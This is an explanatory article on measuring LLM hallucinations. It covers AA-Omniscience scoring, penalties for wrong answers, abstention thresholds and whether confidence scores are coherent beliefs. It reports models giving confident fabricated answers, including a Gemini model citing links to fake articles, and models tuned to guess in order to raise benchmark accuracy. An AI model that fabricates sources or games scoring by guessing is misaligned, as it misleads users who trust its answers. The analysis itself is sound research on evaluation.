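The Apple audit used a classifier in place of human users, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that measuring actual harm would require a study with users. A person might do better than the classifier by noticing that an answer is implausible or contradicts something they already know. They might also do worse, because the classifier learned from examples of the model's answers labelled right or wrong, and users rarely find out which answers were wrong.

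*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that people working with an AI system pay attention to hedges. Its experiment added hedges to all of the system's wrong contributions and no others. Participants then accepted 34% of the wrong contributions, down from 59%, while their acceptance of right ones hardly changed (74% against 79%).

But this required someone who already knew which contributions were wrong. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, they marked 29 wrong contributions and 13 right ones, and none of the changes in acceptance were statistically significant. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%. That increase could be chance, but we would also expect it if seeing some hedges made people trust unhedged statements more.

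The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that users follow incorrect automated advice partly because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that about 11% of people who use AI to find facts every day said they had never encountered a hallucination. Some of them have probably seen one without noticing. Among people who use AI to find facts, 35% of those who rarely or never noticed hallucinations rated chatbots at least six out of ten for trustworthiness, compared with 21% of those who noticed them often. Noticing errors may reduce trust, but people who already distrust chatbots may also check more answers and find more errors.

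### Errors in everyday use

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has collected examples of such errors outside benchmarks. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims they were checking, and found 39 major errors in five months. In one case, ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed a fire in Tel Aviv, and named a news outlet, an exact date and a street. Readers would normally take that much detail as a sign that the answer was well sourced. One Gemini model supplied links for a false claim about King Charles, but they led to fake news articles.

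Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it checked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. OpenAI and Google also objected that the charity had used developer access instead of the consumer apps, and Google said that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, the answers consistently debunked them.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. No chatbot repeated the main false claims on the more sensitive topics, and many answers were accurate. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

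Users who ask about such rules often leave out where they live, so their questions lack a detail, like the shortened questions of Sadi and colleagues. Prescriptions, for example, are free for everyone in Wales, while many people in England pay for them. A chatbot that answers "yes" or "no" to "Are prescriptions free?" without naming a country will be right for some users and wrong for others, and both groups will read the same confident sentence.

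## How AA-Omniscience charges for wrong answers

A chatbot that says it doesn't know gives the user a much clearer warning than one that hedges, because the user can hardly miss it. Many benchmarks discourage models from declining to answer, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer and a guess is sometimes right. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, launched the benchmark in November 2025 and counts it towards its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index.

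### Questions and grades

The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, then revised or removed the poor ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). For example, it narrowed a question about a contract law case by adding that the Privy Council decided it in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one web page rather than knowledge of Python. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the system also tested them on models from many leading labs.

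Models answer from memory, without search or documents. The prompt tells the model to give just the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify a penalty. A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. If the key for the heating value of a fuel is 24.8, then "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect and "I'm not certain" is not attempted. If the model says it doesn't know but names two candidates, one of them right, the reply also counts as not attempted. The grader's instructions aren't entirely consistent, since they count "100.2 million" as correct when the key is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the key is 28.

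In October 2026, version 1.1 cut the question set to 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, added new questions, and corrected existing ones that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new set, and the firm warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

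### Two scores with different denominators

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the shares of all questions with correct, partially correct, incorrect and no answers. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, is

$$\text{Net score} = 100\,(c - i)$$

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The hallucination rate is

$$H = \frac{i}{p+i+a} = \frac{i}{1-c}$$

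AA-Omniscience counts any wrong answer as a "hallucination", and its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies except the correct ones.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At maximum effort, it has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or partially answered another 9%, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). A hypothetical model that gets 40% right, gets 6% wrong and abstains on 54% has a rate of 6/60, or 10%.

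| Question | Figure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many questions does it get right? | Accuracy | 79% | 40% |
| How many more right answers than wrong ones does it give per 100 questions? | Net score | 67 | 34 |
| When it doesn't get a question right, how often does it give a wrong answer? | Hallucination rate | 57% | 10% |
| When it gives an answer, how often is the answer wrong? | Selective risk | 13% | 13% |

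A user who has just received an answer needs the last figure, which is the same for both models. (This figure and the similar ones below leave out partial answers.) The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it can't give the right answer, but a user doesn't know when that is.

News reports often blur this difference. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Voss also writes that it answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, it got at most 2.3% of the questions wrong, and at most 5% of its answers were wrong. Reading the rate this way would be much further off for Fable 5.2, which had a hallucination rate of 57% but got 12% of the questions wrong.

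The same thing happened with real models at the launch. The accuracy and hallucination rates in the table below come from Jackson and colleagues and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last column and the net scores marked "about" are calculated from those two rates. Gemini 3 Pro was added to the list soon afterwards. Its net score and accuracy come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and its hallucination rate comes from *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

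| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 13 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | about −6 | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about −10 | 56% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate at the launch and GPT-5 had one of the highest, but their answers were wrong about equally often. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest hallucination rate in the table but the lowest share of wrong answers.

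A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. Fable 5.2 now declines or partially answers 9% of questions. If it learned the answers to a third of these and nothing else changed, it would get 82% of all questions right and 12% wrong, and would decline or partially answer 6%. Its net score would rise from 67 to 70, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 67%.

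This also affects the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinations, $1-H$, a weight of 5%. Fable gets 7.9 + 2.1 = 10.0 points from these two parts before the improvement and 8.2 + 1.7 = 9.9 after it, so knowing more would slightly lower its score. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for never hallucinating. Using the net score in the index would avoid both problems.

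### How current models score

The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rest come from the current standings, with Fable's calculated as above.

| Model | Effort | Date | Hallucination rate |
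|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | December 2026 | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | December 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | December 2026 | 4% |

The order of the first three models means little. Fable's rate is based on only the roughly 630 questions it didn't get right, so chance could move it by about four points either way. The gap between the Gemini 4 models and the others is far too large to be due to chance.

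Effort levels explain an apparent contradiction in the press. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, noted that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon, which is true at high effort. A week later, Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, described Carbon in the headline as the least likely to hallucinate, which fits only its result at medium effort. With more reasoning, Carbon may find a plausible answer more often and decide to give it. Fable's hallucination rate hardly changes with effort, staying between about 57% and 59%, while its accuracy rises from 77% at high effort to 79% at maximum.

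Carbon led the benchmark in October, but Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it despite a hallucination rate about five times as high. Fable's three highest effort levels now have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon at high effort therefore scores at most 64, and since its hallucination rate is 11%, its accuracy can be at most about 68%. Fable answers many more questions correctly, which more than makes up for its additional errors under this scoring.

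Some of the answers marked wrong are probably right. If 3% of the answer keys were faulty, the rate Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, those keys could account for up to a quarter of Fable's 12%. Artificial Analysis corrected some errors for version 1.1. GPT-5 generated, filtered and revised the original questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions' structure and wording could favour OpenAI's models.

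### Accuracy, size and the hallucination rate

Among the open models tested at launch, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with a rate of 51%, had a better net score than the larger and more accurate Kimi K2 Thinking. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also beat models of similar or larger size. Jackson and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on more than scale.

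A very accurate model can have a high hallucination rate partly because of the formula. A perfectly calibrated model that had 90% confidence in every answer and never declined would have an accuracy of 90% and a net score of 80. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it would give a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right. A weaker model gets many questions on subjects it has barely encountered, and those should be easier to recognise and decline. As a model learns more, the questions it still misses are increasingly ones where its confidence is high enough to answer.

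Google's models show that a model can be accurate and still have a low hallucination rate. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model of its time but had a rate of 88%. Its successor's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) then attributed part of Argon's rise in the Intelligence Index to fewer hallucinations. The questions changed in October, so the comparison is inexact, but that change is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

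A low rate can also be uninformative. In earlier standings on the first version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, 1%, which means it declined or only partially answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, also very small, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1.

### What declining reveals about confidence

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered, but not how sure it was. It treats an answer given at 55% confidence the same as one given at 99%, so some of Fable's wrong answers may have been close to coin flips and others near certainties. The benchmark shows only that the model was confident enough to answer, and outsiders don't know how confident that is. Two models with the same knowledge and the same confidence in each answer could have very different hallucination rates if one answers whenever it is 30% sure and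 the other waits until it is 90% sure. The prompt doesn't state a penalty, so it leaves this threshold open. The gap between the Gemini 4 models and the OpenAI models may therefore come as much from caution as from self-knowledge.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by becoming more cautious, without getting any better at recognizing when it is wrong. If it answers every question and gets 60% right, its hallucination rate is 100%. If it then declines half the questions at random, it gets 30% right and 20% wrong, and its rate falls to 20/70, or 29%. Its remaining answers are still wrong 40% of the time. Its net score correctly drops from 20 to 10, because the random refusals made it less useful.

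Another limitation of the net score is that its one-point penalty rewards a model for answering whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The Behavioral Alignment Score uses the same penalty for a threshold of 50%. That threshold may suit someone who can easily check the answer, but it is too low for a question about a drug dose.

Changing the penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Suppose Carbon's accuracy at high effort is 60%. Its 11% rate, applied to the remaining 40% of questions, means that 4.4% of its answers are wrong. Its net score would be 56, well below Fable's 67. If the penalty for each wrong answer were four points instead of one, Carbon would score 42 and Fable 31.

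Jackson and colleagues worry that the penalty is already too harsh. At the launch, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models tested. They suggest a future version could take off only half a point for a wrong answer. GPT-5 would then have scored about 14 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 5, reversing their order. In practice, even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

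Despite these limits, the benchmark has practical advantages over the confidence measures described earlier. It needs only the text of one reply per question, without token probabilities or a stated percentage, and it scores the reply a user would receive. Unlike a calibration test, AA-Omniscience would penalise a model that reports its confidence accurately when asked but still gives doubtful answers without warning.

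The scores also seem to be stable. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found very little variation in their overall scores. On version 1.1, the public and private questions gave almost the same results across 86 models (a correlation of 0.991), so outsiders can get a good estimate of a model's overall score from the public set. The best model overall may not be the best for a particular job, because rankings differ by domain. At the launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science.

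Anyone who knows a model's accuracy and hallucination rate can also recalculate its score for a different use. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the score is

$$100\,\bigl[c - kH(1-c)\bigr]$$

With $k=1$, this is the net score. For Fable 5.2, it falls to zero when $k$ is about 6.6. If a wrong answer does someone more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, they would be better off not relying on the model's unchecked answers to questions like these.

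## Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer

The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose stating the exact penalty in the question in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026). Three of the paper's four authors work or used to work at OpenAI. The paper and its first version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), both argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks report only accuracy, and developers choose and tune their models to do well on those benchmarks.

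### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer earns one point, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn nothing, the expected scores are

$$\text{guess: } p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0 = p$$
$$\text{abstain: } 0 \le p$$

Guessing therefore never scores worse than answering "I don't know", and it scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that has no information about a person's birthday still has about one chance in 365 of guessing it. Even a perfectly calibrated model loses points on average by answering "I don't know" instead of guessing.

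A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess has an expected score of $p-L(1-p)$, which is above zero only when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the research for general readers, compares two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The table gives their scores per 100 questions at four penalties for a wrong answer.

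| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

The ranking reverses at a penalty of about 0.04, where $24-75L = 22-26L$, so a penalty of 0.05 points per error puts the newer model ahead. At a penalty of one point, even the newer model scores below zero, because 26 of its 48 answers were wrong, and a model that always abstained would have beaten both.

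Kalai and colleagues ran the two models again, first with the plain question and then with an instruction to make their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

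With the instruction, the newer model also has the higher accuracy, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from its greater willingness to guess. The figures also show that GPT-5-mini had chosen fairly well when to abstain. Guessing added answers on about 62% of the questions, and only about 9% of those were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being pushed. (This is approximate, since some answers may have changed between the two runs.)

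### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it explains how the tester will score errors and abstentions. In their main experiment, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$. At $t=0.75$, for example, abstaining earned 75% of the credit, so the model should answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting $t$ from each of these scores and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for a wrong one, so the two ways of scoring reward the same decisions. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 instead of 3.)

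Human exams have long used this method. India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, penalizes wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, with the penalties explained in the instructions. Stating the penalty also avoids a dispute about how harmful an error is. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong passenger limit for a lift, so no single hidden penalty suits both. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess freely about the acronym and hold back about the lift.

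To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the notes that accompany the code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They compared each model's ordinary answers with its results under a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the remedy and then with it.

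| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Penalty of 1, plain question | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

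On plain questions, the remedy lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the scoring, the remedy improved every model's score at all four penalties.

At a penalty of zero, the gain of one or two points comes from having a second attempt. Abstaining is pointless at that penalty, so Kalai and colleagues used a different prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The remedy also used more computation than a single answer, and they did not adjust for the difference.

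The second column of scores shows that a penalty rewards the remedy even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Hidden penalties would therefore be enough to make such remedies attractive to developers. The advantage of stating the penalty is that the same system can also do well when the tester wants a best guess.

Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the scoring rule. They would have scored higher by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence, but a model with reasonable confidence could also score below zero if it ignored the rule.

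### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | A model checks whether the answer is equivalent to the key | None |
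| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice, or a model checks for equivalence | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the reply follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | The code has to pass tests | None |
| WildBench | A model rates the reply from 1 to 10 | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its instructions give a score of 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user.

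Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. The survey is small, and one of the leaderboards belongs to a larger collection that includes tests where "I don't know" is the right answer. AA-Omniscience, which came later, shows that a widely read ranking can include a score that rewards abstaining.

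The survey establishes that guessing raises scores on these benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how much this affected the way developers trained their models. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of SimpleQA's questions at a time when accuracy dominated the leaderboards, so the pressure to guess can't be overwhelming. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that grading amplifies errors that have other causes. It also notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, and a new leaderboard would not change that preference.

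### Facts seen once in training

Kalai and colleagues also offer a theory of where the guesses come from, before benchmarks have any influence. It covers the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, and that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. No pattern can then help the model with a fact it hasn't seen, as with birthdays. Let $s$ be the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

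$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from a weak form of calibration. If 20% of birthday examples appear once and $\delta$ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples, but only 8% with a million.

This result concerns errors about facts the model has never seen. The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates how often a new question will be about an unseen fact, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model could avoid these errors by abstaining on every unseen fact, but abstentions would then be more common in its output than in its training text, which would make $\delta$ large. The result therefore doesn't show that such errors are inevitable in a finished chatbot, which has gone through further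 training.

It also has little bearing on confident errors. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that nearly reaches the minimum error rate. When asked about an unseen birthday, this model picks uniformly at random from 365 dates, giving each a probability of less than 0.3%. It is an extreme version of Model A in the Bond example, and repeating the question would immediately show that it is guessing.

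### Whether models follow the stated penalty

A stated penalty works only if the model compares the threshold with its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, points out that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate this chance accurately.

The evidence on whether models respond to stated penalties is mixed. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini kept answering nearly every question at stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

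*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* shows that a tester could easily mistake a model's response to the prompt's wording for a response to the penalty. It tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious.

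Poor self-knowledge can't be the only reason models fail to follow a stated threshold. In another test, the prompt gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037. Larger models seem to follow the threshold better, but still imprecisely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

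Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a language model must always continue the text, and that its probabilities reflect patterns of words instead of knowledge. They conclude that the model has no basis for choosing when to abstain, and that rewards change only the style of its errors.

The claim that confident errors are inevitable goes too far, because a model can also continue the text with "I don't know." GPT-5-mini did so mostly on questions it would have got wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence and a separate calibrated measure of confidence each helped to predict when a model would abstain, in all four models tested. Kalai and colleagues also gave a simple counterexample in 2025, a system with a database of answers and a calculator that says "I don't know"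 to everything else.

Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case for their own remedy, which checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces it to abstain when a claim fails. This can stop an error however confident the model is, but only on subjects the store covers.

### Errors that no penalty would withhold

Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would withhold an answer only if its confidence was below the threshold. For it to withhold an answer with confidence $p$, the penalty must be above $p/(1-p)$, which is 9 points at 90% confidence and 99 points at 99%. Measured by consistency, Model A's confidence in "David Niven" is 0.40, so any penalty above about 0.67 would make it withhold that answer. Model B's confidence in "Sean Connery" is 1, so it would give that answer whatever the penalty. A penalty high enough to stop a confident wrong answer would also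 make the model withhold every right answer it was less sure of.

The SimpleQA experiment gives a rough idea of how many errors are like Model B's. Subtracting a model's score at a penalty of 1 from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers, and so shows how many errors the remedy left on plain questions.

| Model | Wrong without remedy | Wrong with remedy | Errors left | Score with remedy at a penalty of 9 |
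|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 32% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 32% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 32% | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 67% | −1.5 |

For three of the models, about two thirds of the errors disappeared once the system required two answers to agree. Opus 4.5 had already abstained on about a third of the questions, so it was probably surer of the errors it still made, and most of them remained. Two answers are a weak test of consistency, so some of the remaining errors may be wrong answers that a model repeated by chance. Others may be marking errors. If 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated, the faulty questions could account for up to a third of Gemini's remaining errors.

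A model can score badly because it ignores the penalty or because it is too confident. To separate these two reasons, Wang and colleagues took each model's stated confidence and applied the correct threshold to it themselves, so the model no longer decided when to abstain. The table shows some of their results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled for the size of the penalty.

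| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 |

All ten models tested improved, so a good part of their loss came from failing to act on their stated confidence. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering. A penalty of 10 sets the threshold for answering at 91% confidence, so the remaining losses came from wrong answers given with at least that much stated confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, these losses made up more than half of the original loss. Some of them must come from the exam's many faulty answer keys.

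Incentives explain well why an unsure model answers anyway, but they explain less well why a model is sure of something false. Rewards in training may contribute to false certainty, since Damani and colleagues found that the usual reward left a model stating 100% confidence almost regardless of the question. But a misconception learned from training text would remain under any scoring rule, and Kalai and colleagues themselves list false training text as a separate cause of error.

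Penalties could still reduce confident errors indirectly, by changing which systems developers build. Suppose a developer adds a second model to check Gemini's answers, and for every 100 questions it withholds five of the nine remaining wrong answers and five right ones. Accuracy falls by five points, so the check looks harmful on an ordinary leaderboard, which ranks by accuracy. With a penalty of 3 points for each error, the same change raises the score by 10 points.

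## Whether a confidence score measures strength of belief

A penalty for wrong answers works only if a model's confidence guides its decision to answer, as a belief would. The scores described so far compare confidence with whether the answers are correct. Calling the same number a degree of belief is a larger claim, because the number would have to be consistent with the model's confidence in related answers, stay the same when only the wording changes, affect what the model does, and respond sensibly to new evidence.

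### Bets and the Dutch book

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Sean Connery was the first actor to play James Bond on screen, and nothing otherwise. Someone who considers 70 cents a fair price for it believes the claim to a degree of 70%.

Now suppose a model gives Connery 70% and, when asked separately, gives David Niven 70% as well. They can't both have been first. A bookmaker sells the model both tickets at 70 cents each, and the model loses money whoever it was:

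| First screen Bond | Connery ticket | Niven ticket | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connery | +$0.30 | −$0.70 | −$0.40 |
| Niven | −$0.70 | +$0.30 | −$0.40 |
| Someone else | −$0.70 | −$0.70 | −$1.40 |

Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability always allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A Dutch book is also possible when the probabilities of all the candidates add up to less than 100%. If Connery and Niven were the only candidates and the model gave each 30%, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the model for 60 cents and collect $1.

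Coherent beliefs can still be false. Suppose a model is asked who first played James Bond on screen, and it assigns a probability of 100% to Sean Connery and 0% to everyone else. The correct answer is Barry Nelson, but no Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money whatever the answer turns out to be) can be made against the model.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that bets are a poor way to find out what a language model believes, because a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Damani and colleagues' training reward is the nearest thing to a real payment, but it changes what the model reports, so it can't reveal a belief the model already had. The Dutch book still matters to anyone who acts on a model's numbers, such as a company that loses money because it set prices using incoherent probabilities.

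### Testing confidence against the rules of probability

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested whether any single set of probabilities could explain a model's confidence. Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and they read its confidence in three ways: stated confidence, P(True) and consistency. It answered each question 16 times. The tests were:

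- Rival answers. The confidence in all the different answers to a question should add up to one. This test used 1,500 SimpleQA questions.
- Two-step questions. Confidence in the whole answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the whole should get 0.4.
- Easier questions. A model should be at least as confident about the second step, once it has the answer to the first, as about the whole question.
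- Rephrasing. Confidence should not change when the question means the same thing.
- Calibration and discrimination, again on SimpleQA.

| Test | Stated confidence | P(True) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival answers: average distance of the sum from one | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Two-step questions: average gap | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Calibration error (root mean square) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
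| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Stated confidence and P(True) fail the first test badly. A distance of about five means that the scores typically summed to around six, as if the model had given six different answers and was almost certain of each. The model judged each answer without seeing the others, which probably made this worse. Wu and colleagues got better scores by asking for three candidates and their probabilities together.

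The good result for stated confidence on two-step questions is weak evidence that it measures strength of belief. If a model states 100% confidence in every answer, its confidence in the full answer equals the product of its confidence in the two steps, because 1 = 1 × 1. Always stating 100% also makes the score look stable when a question is reworded. Consistency, which takes a wider range of values, changed by 0.16 on average between two wordings. Consistency's perfect score on rival answers is also no evidence about the model, because the shares of 16 answers always add up to one.

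Measured by consistency, the model was less confident about the easier question in 31% of cases. A coherent model can fail both this test and the one for two-step questions, although Matta and colleagues treat the result as incoherence in the model itself. Suppose a model is asked where the first screen Bond was born. It is 99% sure that he was Connery and certain that Connery was born in Edinburgh, so it is 99% sure of "Edinburgh". It is then told the correct first step, Barry Nelson, and asked where Nelson was born. It is only 40% sure of its answer, so its confidence is lower on the "easier" question. The product for the two-step test is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, far below 0.99. The model's confidence fell because it was confidently wrong about the first step and then received new information. Its probabilities are still coherent, and no bookmaker could exploit them.

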